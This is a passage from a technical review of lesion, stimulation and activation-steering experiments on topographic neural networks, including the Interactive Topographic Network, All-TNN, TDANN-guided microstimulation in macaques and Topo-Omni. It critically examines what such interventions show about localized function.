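For each location k, xₖ is 1 if the lesion covers it and mₖ is 1 if the function depends on it. In the linear version, the deficit equals R. In the threshold version, the deficit is 0 until R passes a value T and 1 after that. Pombo and colleagues also used an S-shaped logistic curve, on the grounds that spare capacity should hide the first losses and that the deficit should level off once the damage is severe. They print it as 1/(1 + e^(20R − 6)), which falls as R grows and so describes the ability that remains. With the sign of the exponent reversed, it gives the deficit:

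| Share of the region silenced (R) | Linear | Threshold, T = 0.25 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.98 |

All three columns describe an ability that depends only on one compact region, so a gradual decline is not evidence that the ability is spread over the sheet. It also does not show that the network fails gradually on any single input. If the network abruptly stops recognising each of 100 faces at a different level of damage, average accuracy will still decline smoothly.

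Thresholds can also create false selectivity. Suppose face and object recognition depend on exactly the same units, but face recognition fails once more than 20% of them are silenced and object recognition fails once more than 40% are. With 30% silenced, the losses are 1 for faces and 0 for objects. The selectivity is 1.00, the highest possible score, although the two abilities share every unit. Testing several lesion sizes instead of one would show that object recognition also fails when somewhat more units are silenced.

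The location of the most damaging lesion can also be misleading. Pombo and colleagues simulated 400 lesions on a 42-by-42 grid where a function depended on area A together with either B or C. The lesions' orientation varied with their location, and a standard point-by-point analysis identified, with high confidence, a region very different from the true one. With disc-shaped lesions, if an ability survives the loss of either of two areas but not both, the most damaging disc may be centred between them, on units that contribute nothing to the ability. Using smaller discs or lesioning two places at once can reveal this error.

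### Opposite deficits from two lesions

Neuropsychologists traditionally test whether one ability is more fragile than another by looking for a double dissociation. If one lesion impairs face recognition but spares scene recognition, and another does the reverse, neither ability is more fragile in general.

Each lesion must cause a larger loss than the other on one of the tests. Suppose the first causes losses of 0.3 for faces and 0.1 for scenes, and the second 0.7 for faces and 0.9 for scenes. Each lesion impairs a different ability more, but the second causes larger losses on both. Damage to a single shared resource could explain this if mild damage affects faces more and severe damage affects scenes more. Bullinaria calls such results resource artefacts. If the losses are instead 0.8 for faces and 0.2 for scenes with one lesion, and 0.2 and 0.8 with the other, this explanation fails, because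 further damage to a shared resource can't make faces worse and scenes better.

Bullinaria cites two patients with reading disorders who meet this standard. One read 67% of concrete words, such as names of objects, but 13% of abstract words. The other read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. A traditional interpretation of these cases is that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

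David Plaut, who later helped design the Interactive Topographic Network, challenged this inference in 1995 in *Double dissociation without modularity*. He examined a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings and has no separate components for abstract and concrete words. As Bullinaria explains, damage to the connections leading from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections leading to a group of "clean-up" units, which correct errors in the meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words have more features in this network, so they rely heavily on the clean-up units. Abstract words have fewer features and depend more on the direct route from the letters, although both kinds of word use both sets of connections.

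Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "module". In his work with Nick Chater, random damage to networks that spread their processing over many units produced only single dissociations, with one kind of item always more robust. Small networks did show double dissociations, because one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module, but these disappeared as the networks grew. He recommends tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. However, a patch lesion removes many similar units at once, so it may still have a large effect on the next layer, even in a large network.

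Bullinaria notes that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in 1988, listed topographic maps among the systems that can produce dissociations, even double ones, without having modules. The primary visual cortex is an example. Damage to opposite ends of its map causes blindness in different parts of the visual field, but the tissue does the same work throughout and has no border between the two ends. On an artificial sheet, an experimenter can check for this by moving the patch a unit or two at a time. If the deficit shifts gradually from faces to scenes, the two regions are probably parts of a continuous map. An abrupt shift would suggest a real boundary, although wide patches tend to make even a sharp change look gradual.

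A double dissociation doesn't require localized damage. When Cui and colleagues zeroed weights across the network's layers that mattered for one language, the model became worse specifically at predicting the brain activity of people listening to that language. This measures similarity to the brain rather than language ability, but the pattern is much like the one researchers may take as evidence of separate regions.

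Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, though even a single dissociation can count against a theory if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. In a topographic network, a double dissociation is good evidence that two abilities depend on two patches to different degrees, but it doesn't show that either patch has only one function. A single pair of lesions is weak evidence even for the difference. Plaut found that lesions of the same size can vary in their effects, so he warned against relying on single cases. An experimenter should therefore repeat the lesions in several networks trained from different random starting weights and report the spread of results.

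### When later layers compensate

A network may use a patch heavily and still perform almost as well when the patch is disabled. McGrath and colleagues found this with whole layers in a language model of 7 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured in two ways how each layer affected the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers recompute their outputs.

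McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of a lesion to be at least as large as its direct effect, because a lesion should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, an increase they call the Hydra effect. Some of the later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. The Hydra effect occurred even though they had trained the model without dropout, which silences random units during training and so might be expected to teach a network to cope with damage.

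Suppose a patch adds 4 points to the score of the correct answer. After the lesion, one later layer adds 2 more points than before, and another subtracts 1 point less. The score falls by only 1 point, so an experimenter who looks only at the lesion's effect would conclude that the patch contributes 1 point instead of 4.

Some compensation happens without backup units. In most language models, a step called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before it is used. Removing one contribution often shrinks the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that is left. If the size falls by 10%, the remaining contributions grow by about 11%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this step alone can make up for around 30% of the direct effect of an attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. The estimate is an average over many layers,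 for the tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Compensation of all kinds varied so much from token to token that it was extremely difficult to summarise in one number.

Compensation can make a lesion look selective too. If a patch contributes equally to faces and objects, but later layers can replace only the lost information about objects, the deficit will appear confined to faces. To check for this, the experimenter can silence the patch while holding all later layers, except the final step that reads out the answer, at the activations they had in the intact network. This isolates the patch's direct effect on each ability. If a patch has a large direct effect but a small total effect, the network normally uses it but can do without it. The experimenter can also silence the patch together with the layers that compensate for it.

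## Damage placed by position in vision networks

Blauch and colleagues silenced circular patches centred on the face, object and scene regions of their Interactive Topographic Network, and measured recognition in all three domains after each lesion. Each lesion impaired recognition most in its own domain, but also impaired it in the other two.

### The network and its regions

The network's three sheets represent successive areas of the inferotemporal cortex, where the primate face patches lie. Each of the 1,024 positions on a sheet holds one excitatory unit, which can only raise the activity of the units it connects to, and one inhibitory unit, which can only lower it. Excitatory units send output within their own sheet and to the next sheet or, from the last sheet, to the layer that classifies the picture. Inhibitory units act only within their own sheet. Because units on a sheet influence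 one another, the network processes each picture over several time steps.

Blauch and colleagues trained the early layers on equal numbers of pictures of faces, objects and scenes, then froze those layers. They trained the sheets on 300 categories: 100 people, 100 kinds of object or animal, and 100 kinds of scene, with 500 pictures per category. In their preprint, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2021) report that the trained network correctly named 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes. Random guessing would be correct about 0.3% of the time.

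The three regions also have internal structure. Blauch and colleagues sorted the object categories into three groups by the weights connecting the last sheet to each category's output. One group was mostly birds, reptiles and other non-mammals, another was mostly dogs and other mammals, and the third was mostly inanimate things such as clocks and tools. Each group relied most heavily on a different part of the sheet. Faces divided similarly by gender and hair colour, and scenes by whether they were indoors or outdoors. An average score over 100 object categories could therefore hide the effect of damaging a small patch that mattered for tools but not for dogs.

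### Silencing a disc

To place a lesion, Blauch and colleagues measured how strongly each unit on the last sheet preferred a domain, blurred the resulting map, and found its peak. They set the activations of the units nearest the peak to zero at every time step and tested the network without retraining it. They present two disc sizes as typical, 20% of the sheet (about 205 units) and 30% (about 307 units). Even the smaller disc is large, at about 16 units across, or half the width of the sheet.

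With the 20% disc, accuracy fell significantly in all three domains, and significantly more in the domain at the centre of the lesion. Blauch and colleagues call the losses in the other domains milder, but they show the sizes of these losses only in a plot and report just their significance in the text. With 10,000 test pictures per domain, even a drop of a percentage point or two could be statistically significant.

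Blauch and colleagues also silenced the most selective units for each domain wherever they lay, to check whether the spillover came only from the disc's poor fit to an irregular region. When they silenced 20% of the units this way, accuracy again fell most in the preferred domain. It also fell in the other domains, but less than with a disc, so irregular borders may explain part of the spillover but not all of it.

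However, the loss in the preferred domain was smaller too, which is surprising if face recognition depends mainly on the most face-selective units. Picking units one by one may leave more near-copies in place than removing a disc does. Or the reason may be that the selectivity score measures how reliably a unit distinguishes faces from other pictures, not how much it helps to tell people apart. Either way, spillover may have fallen partly because the lesion was weaker, rather than because it was better targeted.

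Larger lesions caused more spillover. Blauch and colleagues silenced the most face-selective units in two simpler versions of the network, one without separate excitatory and inhibitory units and one that also lacked connections within a sheet. Silencing 20% of units caused somewhat weaker deficits than in the full network, which they take as a sign of stronger specialization. Losses rose in all three domains when they silenced 30% and then 40%.

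### One graded system or three modules

Blauch and colleagues conclude that the network is "highly specialized but not fully modular". In their view, which they call graded specialization, a single system learns all three domains, and many units contribute to more than one domain to different degrees. Training and wiring limits are enough to group units with similar preferences into regions, so the network needs no part designed in advance for faces.

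Plaut and Behrmann had made a similar argument in 2011 with a model of how the brain divides faces and words between its two halves. That model also favoured short connections, and it was further biased by an input laid out like the visual field and a language output on the left. According to Blauch and colleagues, it reproduced the brain's tendency to handle words on the left and faces on the right, both near the areas that receive input from the centre of gaze. If both sides handle words and faces, but in unequal amounts, damage on the left should mainly impair reading and slightly impair face recognition. Uneven losses of this kind were common in the Back of the Brain project.

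The Interactive Topographic Network has neither of these biases and still forms regions. Blauch and colleagues therefore argue that connections with distant parts of the brain may help determine where a region lies, but aren't necessary for regions to form.

The same lesions also offer some support for separate modules. Three lesions of equal size each did the most harm to a different domain, so the pattern can't come from one domain being more fragile than the rest. When Blauch and colleagues silenced units in order of selectivity, they reported losses in the other domains for lesions of 20% or more. This suggests that smaller lesions did little harm outside the preferred domain, which would fit each domain having its own core of units.

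The growth of the spillover is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a large enough lesion must extend beyond any single region. If the three domains divided the 1,024 positions equally, each would have about 341. A 40% lesion removes about 410 units, so at least 69 would have to come from other regions, even in a perfectly modular network. If the face region had only 256 units, a quarter of the sheet, a 30% lesion would take about 51 from its neighbours. Only lesions clearly smaller than the region can show whether its units serve more than one domain.

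The losses could also reflect general disruption, even if the network has modules. Silencing a fifth of the sheet changes the input to the surviving units, so scene recognition might suffer even if face units carry no information about scenes. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the version without connections within a sheet, silencing some units on the last sheet should leave the activity of the others unchanged, yet losses still spread to all three domains as the lesion grew. The output layer may still have come to rely on the average activity of the silenced units. Setting the units to their averages instead of zero would have tested this.

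On balance, the results count against strict modules, since even the 20% lesions affected all three domains. They are compatible with each domain having its own core and sharing the surrounding units with the other domains.

They also do not show whether the map contributed to the separation. Blauch and colleagues report lesions only for versions with strong maps, not for the one with the wiring cost alone, which formed no map of the three domains. Silencing the most face-selective units in that version would have shown whether face recognition was just as separable without a map. The comparison would have been fair because that version was about as accurate as the full network.

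### Damage to the first layer of the All-TNN

Lu and colleagues also chose which units to silence by their position on a sheet. In their All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN), each point of the picture has its own feature detectors, whereas an ordinary image-recognition network applies the same set at every point. Positions on the first sheet therefore correspond to positions in the picture, and a lesion there mostly affects one part of the visual field.

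In the June 2025 version of the paper, the researchers tested five networks at each of three penalty strengths, using photographs from 565 categories. They moved a window of 8 by 8 units over the first sheet and measured how much the units' preferred edge directions varied within it. They then silenced either the 25% of units in the most uniform surroundings or the 25% in the most varied. The table gives the share of photographs the networks named correctly.

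| Strength of the smoothness penalty | Intact | Most uniform 25% silenced | Most varied 25% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 30.5% | 21.1% |
| 10 | 35.9% | 29.1% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 10.1% |

In every network trained with the penalty, losing the varied units did much more harm than losing the less varied ones. In the networks trained without it, losing the varied units did less harm, although variety was almost constant across the sheet. The smoothness of the map is therefore a useful guide to which units can be removed with less harm, but only in networks trained with the penalty.

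Uniformity is a less reliable guide to which units can be silenced than the 2023 preprint suggested. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues silenced half the units in uniform regions, and the networks kept about 91% of their original accuracy. In the published version, at a penalty of 10, silencing only a quarter of the units left about 81%. One possible reason is that the earlier networks were trained with dropout, which the published methods don't mention.

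Silencing the uniform units also did more damage when the penalty was stronger. It lowered performance by 4.0 percentage points at the weakest setting, 6.8 at the middle one and 11.2 at the strongest. If the penalty only created spare copies, the drop should have become smaller. Perhaps silencing a quarter of the sheet removes whole groups of near-copies at once, leaving no spares.

The varied region was at the centre of the sheet, so Lu and colleagues tested whether its position explained its importance. They trained one network on pictures shifted 30 pixels down and to the right, a fifth of the picture's width. The varied region moved in the same direction. This network named 25% of pictures correctly when intact, 22.1% without its uniform units and 3.5% without its varied ones. The centre of the sheet therefore has no special role. But the useful part of the picture had also moved, so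 the experiment can't show whether the varied units mattered because of their variety or because they covered the object.

These lesions show little about whether capabilities are localized, because Lu and colleagues scored only overall accuracy. A network that loses information from the middle of a photograph will misidentify most objects, regardless of their category. The last sheet would be a better place to test localization, because every unit there receives information from the whole picture, and units that prefer faces, places and tools form clusters. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues proposed silencing the face-selective units in the later layers as a model of brain injury. The published version repeats the proposal but reports no such lesion.

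### Simulating drugs and electric currents

Experiments on monkeys provide another way to test a map. Researchers can inject muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons near the injection site, or pass a small current through an electrode to activate neurons near it. *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) proposed the deficits from silencing neurons as a constraint on models of object recognition. A model can meet this constraint only if its units have positions, because those positions determine which units the drug would reach.

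Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, ran such tests on a TDANN, the kind of network that Margalit and colleagues developed. They simulated three interventions: muscimol, electrical stimulation, and optogenetic suppression, in which light silences neurons. Each simulation changes a unit's activity by an amount that depends on the unit's distance from the intervention site. They set the simulations' parameters from recordings of neurons and didn't adjust anything to fit the monkeys' behaviour.

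They then checked the network against five findings from four earlier monkey studies. Two are about telling male from female faces, one under muscimol and one under optogenetic suppression, and a third is about recognising objects under muscimol. The other two are about how electrical stimulation affects recognising that a picture shows a face and identifying the face. The topographic network reproduced all five findings, and a network with units at random positions reproduced only one.

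The difference makes sense because a simulated injection silences many similar units on a smooth map but an arbitrary mixture of units on a random one. The result is good evidence that the positions of units matter when damage is local. The three suppression tests also closely resemble patch lesions of a TDANN.

But each test was pass or fail, and the network passed if it reproduced the study's main qualitative finding. Suppressing a face patch could badly harm the judgement of faces and moderately harm everything else, and the network would pass as easily as if only the judgement of faces had suffered. Schrimpf and colleagues also claim success only for pictures in the half of the visual field opposite the treated side of the brain.

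Electrical stimulation is less local than a disc-shaped lesion. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, give the change in a unit's activity at distance d from the electrode as

Δr = min(r₀ + γf, r_max) × e^(−d/λ)

Here r₀ is a baseline firing rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the number of pulses per second, and γ converts pulses into extra firing. The first factor can't exceed r_max, which is 200 spikes per second. The length λ sets how quickly the effect fades with distance and increases with the current.

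At a distance of λ, the effect is 37% of its value at the electrode, and at 2λ it is 14%. But a wider ring of the sheet also contains more units. If units are evenly spaced on a large sheet, the share of the total effect that falls within a distance R is

1 − (1 + R/λ) × e^(−R/λ)

Only 26% of the added activity lies within R = λ of the stimulated point, and 59% within R = 2λ. Most of it therefore lies outside the small area where the effect is strongest. If a region is only one or two λ across, stimulating its centre will also affect its neighbours considerably.

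### Using the map to choose sites in monkeys

Mehrer and colleagues used such a simulation to decide where to stimulate the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques with implanted electrodes. They recorded the electrodes' responses to 4,000 computer-generated pictures and compared them with the responses of 43 trained TDANNs. In the best-matching networks, they moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes over the deepest sheet until its responses agreed as closely as possible with those of the real grid. This gave every real electrode a counterpart on the sheet.

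For each candidate electrode, Mehrer and colleagues generated sequences of seven pictures that should change activity at that electrode step by step without changing activity at the others. A monkey saw one picture from a sequence for 200 milliseconds and then chose which of the two end pictures was more similar to it. On half of the trials, a 50-microampere current passed through the electrode. If this current acts like natural activity, it should shift the monkey's choices towards the end picture that activates the site more. Mehrer and colleagues ran the same trials in the network first and chose the combinations of site and sequence with the largest predicted shifts.

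In the first experiment, combinations with larger predicted shifts tended to produce larger shifts in the monkeys' choices (the correlation was 0.58 in one animal and 0.53 in the other). But averaged over all combinations, the choices did not shift significantly in the predicted direction. A second experiment used more closely spaced electrodes, which gave more candidate sites, but only one monkey took part because the other's implant was failing. The average shift in the predicted direction was significant (p = 0.043), but the correlation between predicted and observed shifts was only 0.09.

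The two results conflict less than they seem to. The p-value of 0.8 for the second correlation implies that it was computed from about ten combinations. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the second experiment neither confirms nor refutes the first. A bigger weakness is that Mehrer and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not stimulate randomly chosen sites for comparison, so using the network to choose sites may have contributed little to the shift in the second experiment.

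The design also limits what the study can show about locality. The monkey could choose only between the two end pictures of a sequence made for the site under test, so these trials would not have revealed whether the current also changed how it perceived other things. A shift towards the preferred picture suggests that activity near the electrode can influence that judgement, but doesn't show that the judgement depends on this site or that the site has no other function.

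Mehrer and colleagues looked for broader effects only in the network. They trained a decoder to turn activity on the deepest sheet back into a picture, then simulated stimulation at face-selective sites while the network processed pictures of other things. In one decoded picture a cat's tail turned into a second face, and in another a bear's face grew larger. Stimulating sites with little preference for faces did not reliably produce these changes. Similarly, an epilepsy patient reported seeing faces on top of whatever he was looking at when doctors stimulated a face-selective part of his brain.

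In both examples the simulated current reached 1,000 microamperes, 20 times the current used in the monkeys. According to the formula, a current that strong spreads much further over the sheet. The decoder was also trained only on normal activity, so its pictures of this abnormal state may not be accurate. The examples suggest that the face region can add a face to what the network represents, but they don't show how well the network could still recognise the cat.

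## Interventions on category-selective units in topographic transformers

In two 2026 studies, researchers intervened on units in topographic transformers and measured the effect on the networks' output. Both groups chose the units by their responses rather than their positions, so neither group was strictly lesioning patches.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, suppressed the most face-selective units of Topo-Omni, a model that handles video, sound and text. The model almost completely stopped recognising faces as faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, copied activations from one image to another in small image-recognition transformers.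 The units most active for a category influenced the output more in networks trained with a smoothness penalty than in those trained without one.

### One sheet for a whole model

Topo-Omni is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Its vision encoder and audio encoder have 32 layers each, and a 36-layer language module combines their outputs and writes the answer. After every layer, AlKhamissi and colleagues inserted a learned matrix W, which converts the layer's activations h into the activations s of an equal number of units on the sheet. The pseudo-inverse of W, written W⁺, converts them back for the next layer:

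s = Wh, then h = W⁺s

Each layer's units fill a rectangle on the sheet, and successive layers occupy adjacent rectangles. The vision and audio parts are side by side, with the language module above them. The spatial loss has the same form as TopoLM's, but its neighbourhoods can cross the borders between layers, so the loss also favours smooth transitions from one layer to the next.

To preserve the model's abilities, the researchers had the original model write captions for 4,364 videos and trained Topo-Omni to reproduce them. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni answered 43.78% of questions correctly, compared with 43.70% for the non-topographic twin, which had the same training without the spatial loss, and 43.35% for the original model. None of the differences was significant, whereas earlier topographic networks usually lost some accuracy.

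One possible reason is that W can smooth the map without changing the computation. As long as W is invertible, W⁺ undoes it exactly. Suppose two original units vary equally and independently, and W makes each sheet unit the sum of one original unit and half of the other. If the original activations are 4 and 2, the sheet activations are 5 and 4. The two sheet units have a correlation of 0.8, so the map looks smooth, yet W⁺ recovers 4 and 2 and the next layer's input is unchanged. Training may have changed the other weights too, and AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report how much of the smoothing came from W alone. As with the earlier networks, a smooth map is poor evidence of local computation.

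An intervention on the sheet changes the computation, and its effect can spread across the original units when W⁺ converts the activations back. In the example, setting the first sheet unit to 0 and leaving the second at 4 changes both original units, from 4 and 2 to about −2.7 and 5.3. The amount of spread in Topo-Omni depends on how far training moved W from its starting point, which was close to the identity matrix. With the identity matrix, each sheet unit would be a copy of one original unit, so silencing it would change only that unit.

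Topo-Omni's design has an advantage over TopoLM's for lesion experiments. In TopoLM, information from earlier layers can bypass a lesion through the residual stream. Topo-Omni's sheet holds everything that one layer passes to the next, so information can get around a silenced unit only through other units on the sheet.

### Suppressing and driving the face units

AlKhamissi and colleagues identified face-selective units by showing the model videos of faces and objects. They used similar contrasts for bodies, scenes, objects and written words, and found clusters for all five categories in the vision encoder.

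The preferences in these clusters were weak on average. The face cluster had a d′ of 0.36, which on the usual definition means the average response to faces was 0.36 standard deviations higher than the average response to other things. If the responses follow bell curves, a unit with this preference responds more to a random face video than to a random video of something else only about 60% of the time. The other four clusters had values from 0.14 for objects to 0.21 for bodies and scenes. Many units with weak preferences can still provide a reliable signal when their responses are combined.

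The intervention shifts the target units' activations by a fixed vector:

a′ = a + λv

Here v is the units' average response to one category minus their average response to all the others. A positive λ drives the units towards the category, and a negative λ suppresses it. The method adapts that of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which used such vectors to change the behaviour of a language model.

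The researchers suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder. (The methods section defines them slightly differently, as the top 10% of units within the face region.) Face identification fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected. When they suppressed the body, scene or object units instead, face identification fell only modestly. They measured all of this on videos they had not used to find the units.

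In the driving test, the share of face units driven ranged from 5% to 30%. At 15%, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every input. Driving the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects.

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the targets as a compact patch of the sheet, but they ranked units by selectivity and did not require the targets to be adjacent. They also blurred the published maps to imitate a brain scan, which may make the clusters look more solid than they are. The clustering is real, since the twin's selective units remained scattered after the same kind of blurring. But the interventions acted on individual units, and a blurred map can't show how many unselected units lay among the targets.

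### Whether the units are necessary

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude on the project's website that the face-selective units are "necessary & sufficient for face perception". Their evidence that the units are necessary is the suppression test, which shows that changing a small share of the model's units can stop it from reporting faces while doing little harm to three other categories. However, the test subtracts a vector, which is different from deleting the units or the information they carry.

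The invented numbers below illustrate the difference. They are the target units' activity along the face direction, scaled so that the average is 1 for faces and 0 for everything else. In this example, later layers classify an input as a face whenever the value is above 0.5.

| Intervention | Face | Other input | Difference | Is the face reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
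| Subtract v once | 0 | −1 | 1 | No |
| Subtract v three times | −2 | −3 | 1 | No |
| Set every input to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |

Only the intervention in the last row removes the information. Subtracting a vector leaves faces and other inputs as far apart as before, so a network that learned to use a lower threshold could tell them apart again. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a related weakness in language models. The vector shifts every input by the same amount, however much of the target behaviour is already present, so it doesn't bring all inputs to a common level.

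AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report the value of λ, so it is unclear how far they shifted the activations outside their normal range. Intervening at several layers may have increased the shift. The original steering method adds its vector at one layer, but Topo-Omni's vision encoder has 32 layers, and each passes its whole state to the next. If the target units in three successive layers write to the same dimensions of that state, subtracting v at each layer shifts those dimensions by roughly 3v.

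The size of the drop also suggests that the intervention shifted the model's answers rather than removing information. If the model had to choose among the four categories, random guessing would identify 25% of the faces, so a score near zero would mean that the model was biased against the answer "face". Its wrong answers would help to settle this, for instance by showing whether it labeled every face a body.

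The task was also easier to disrupt than the one Blauch and colleagues used, in which a network had to tell 100 people apart. Topo-Omni only had to recognise that a video showed a face, which people with prosopagnosia can usually still do. The results therefore don't show whether the face units help distinguish individuals, or whether suppressing them would harm related skills such as reading expressions.

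The test with the other regions is weaker than it looks because AlKhamissi and colleagues report only its effect on faces. They don't show that suppressing the scene units harmed scene recognition. Those units have weaker preferences, so their vector v may be shorter, and subtracting it may have had little effect on any category. Without that check, they have shown only a single dissociation. Pitcher and colleagues (2009), whom they cite as a parallel, used magnetic stimulation of the human brain and reported a triple dissociation of faces, bodies and objects.

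Units in the body cluster responded to faces about as strongly as to bodies, yet suppressing them left face recognition almost intact. Perhaps the model doesn't use their responses to faces. Or subtracting the vector for bodies may have left those responses usable, since that vector points away from the average response to all other categories, including faces. Setting the units to their average activations would distinguish these explanations, because it would remove their information about both categories.

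AlKhamissi and colleagues also infer that face recognition depends on the face cluster and not on selective units elsewhere on the sheet, but the experiment doesn't establish this. When they searched beyond the vision encoder, they found category-selective units in the language module as well. All visual information reaches that module through the vision encoder, so suppressing face units in the encoder would also deprive the language module's units of their normal input. Cohen and colleagues raised the same possibility for brain lesions outside the fusiform face area. To test whether the language module's units matter, an experimenter would have to suppress them alone.

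Similar doubts apply to localizer studies of ordinary language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that lesioning a set of units can impair a model even if the set omits some relevant units, and that a localizer may pick out a few outlier units whose loss would disrupt almost any task. The second problem is less serious for Topo-Omni, which still recognised other categories after the suppression.

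### Whether they are sufficient

The driving test shows that added activity in some of the face units can override the input picture. This goes beyond earlier simulations of electrical stimulation because the researchers measured the model's own answers instead of decoding its activity into a picture.

But "sufficient" may overstate this result. The added vector contains the average difference between faces and everything else, so it supplies the evidence that later layers normally use to report a face. Those layers still produce the answer, and the experiment doesn't show that the face units could recognise a face without the rest of the vision encoder. It also tests only the answer "face", so it doesn't show whether a model that gives this answer to a picture of a beach still retains the information that the picture shows a beach.

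The weaker effects in other categories are hard to interpret because, unless the experimenter rescales the vectors, weakly selective units receive a smaller perturbation at the same λ. A fair comparison would use vectors of equal length for all categories.

A random vector of that length would also show how much any disturbance of this size changes the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses this control to audit steering in language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report it, though a random vector would be unlikely to make the model report faces in particular. This control would be more useful for the suppression test, where almost any severe disturbance could make the model worse at its task. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares the units a localizer selects with random units and with the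 least active ones. In Topo-Omni, the tests on body, scene and object units partly serve as such a control.

### What the map contributed

These experiments do not show that the spatial penalty made face recognition easier to isolate. The twin was a suitable control, but AlKhamissi and colleagues compared it with Topo-Omni only on other measures, such as clustering, accuracy and similarity to brain responses. They report no suppression or driving of the twin's units in the main text or supplement.

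Their other comparisons suggest that the twin would behave similarly. The two networks had selective populations of comparable size and strength, though the twin's were scattered over the sheet. The average response profiles of the selective units also correlated about equally with those of the matching brain regions (mean 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the twin). The researchers conclude that the spatial loss rearranges the responses without distorting them. If so, subtracting a face vector from the twin's top face units should also stop it from reporting faces, and the clean result would depend little on the map.

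AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that localizers allow similar ablations in non-topographic models. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2024) had already used a localizer to find units that ordinary language models need for their tasks. An experimenter who can select and alter individual units does not need them to be adjacent. AlKhamissi and colleagues mainly propose using the map to simulate local interventions, such as electrical or magnetic stimulation.

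### Patching the most active units

Ranka and colleagues did compare topographic networks with non-topographic twins. They trained vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and process them much as a language model processes words, to sort photographs into 100 classes. They used three penalty strengths and trained three networks at each, starting from different random weights. The penalty is

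L = α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of adjacent units on the sheet and α sets the strength.

Ranka and colleagues call this penalty TopoLoss, but it differs from Deb and colleagues' TopoLoss, which uses cosine similarity to compare the weight sheet with a blurred copy. Doubling all the weights would quadruple the new penalty but leave the original unchanged, because cosine similarity ignores size. Ranka and colleagues also smoothed the output weights of the attention layers, whereas Deb and colleagues smoothed the last feed-forward layer of each block in their vision transformer. The results may therefore not hold for the original TopoNets.

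For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units that were most active for pictures of that class. They recorded these units' activations for one such picture, copied them into the network while it processed a picture of another class, and measured how much the output scores changed. They then did the same with 16 random units and divided the first change by the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that the most active units had no more influence than random ones.

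The table also gives the average distance between the 16 units on the 16-by-24 sheet. Units in a random set of 16 would be 10.62 apart on average.

| Penalty strength (α) | Accuracy | Patching ratio | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 9.95 |

Even without the penalty, the most active units had more influence than random ones, as expected, since copying large activations usually has a larger effect. With the strongest penalty, this advantage was about two-thirds greater. Lower accuracy can't fully explain the increase, because the advantage also grew at the middle strength, where accuracy did not fall.

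Even at the strongest setting, the units were still scattered over the sheet, only 6.1% closer together than in the twins. A solid 4 by 4 block would have an average distance between units of about 2.1, so the penalty moved the units only about 8% of the way from a random arrangement to a compact patch. Ranka and colleagues' term for these sets, "topographic clusters", overstates how compact they are.

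The middle setting is even harder to reconcile with that name. The units became more influential there, with the ratio rising by 0.59, more than half of the total increase, but the distance between them did not change significantly.

The penalty may have increased the joint influence of the most active units, regardless of their location, by making them push scores in the same direction. If 16 units each change a score by 1 point, the total change is 16 when they all push the same way, but typically about 4 when each is independently as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Alternatively, the penalty may have made their activations larger relative to those of other units. Comparing them with random sets of equally active units would test this second explanation.

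The penalty hardly changed how selective individual units were. Ranka and colleagues scored each unit from 0 (responds equally to all 100 classes) to 1 (responds to only one class). The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 at the strongest setting. A unit that responded equally to 34 classes and to no others would score about the same. Copying or silencing the units most active for one class would therefore also affect how the network represents many others.

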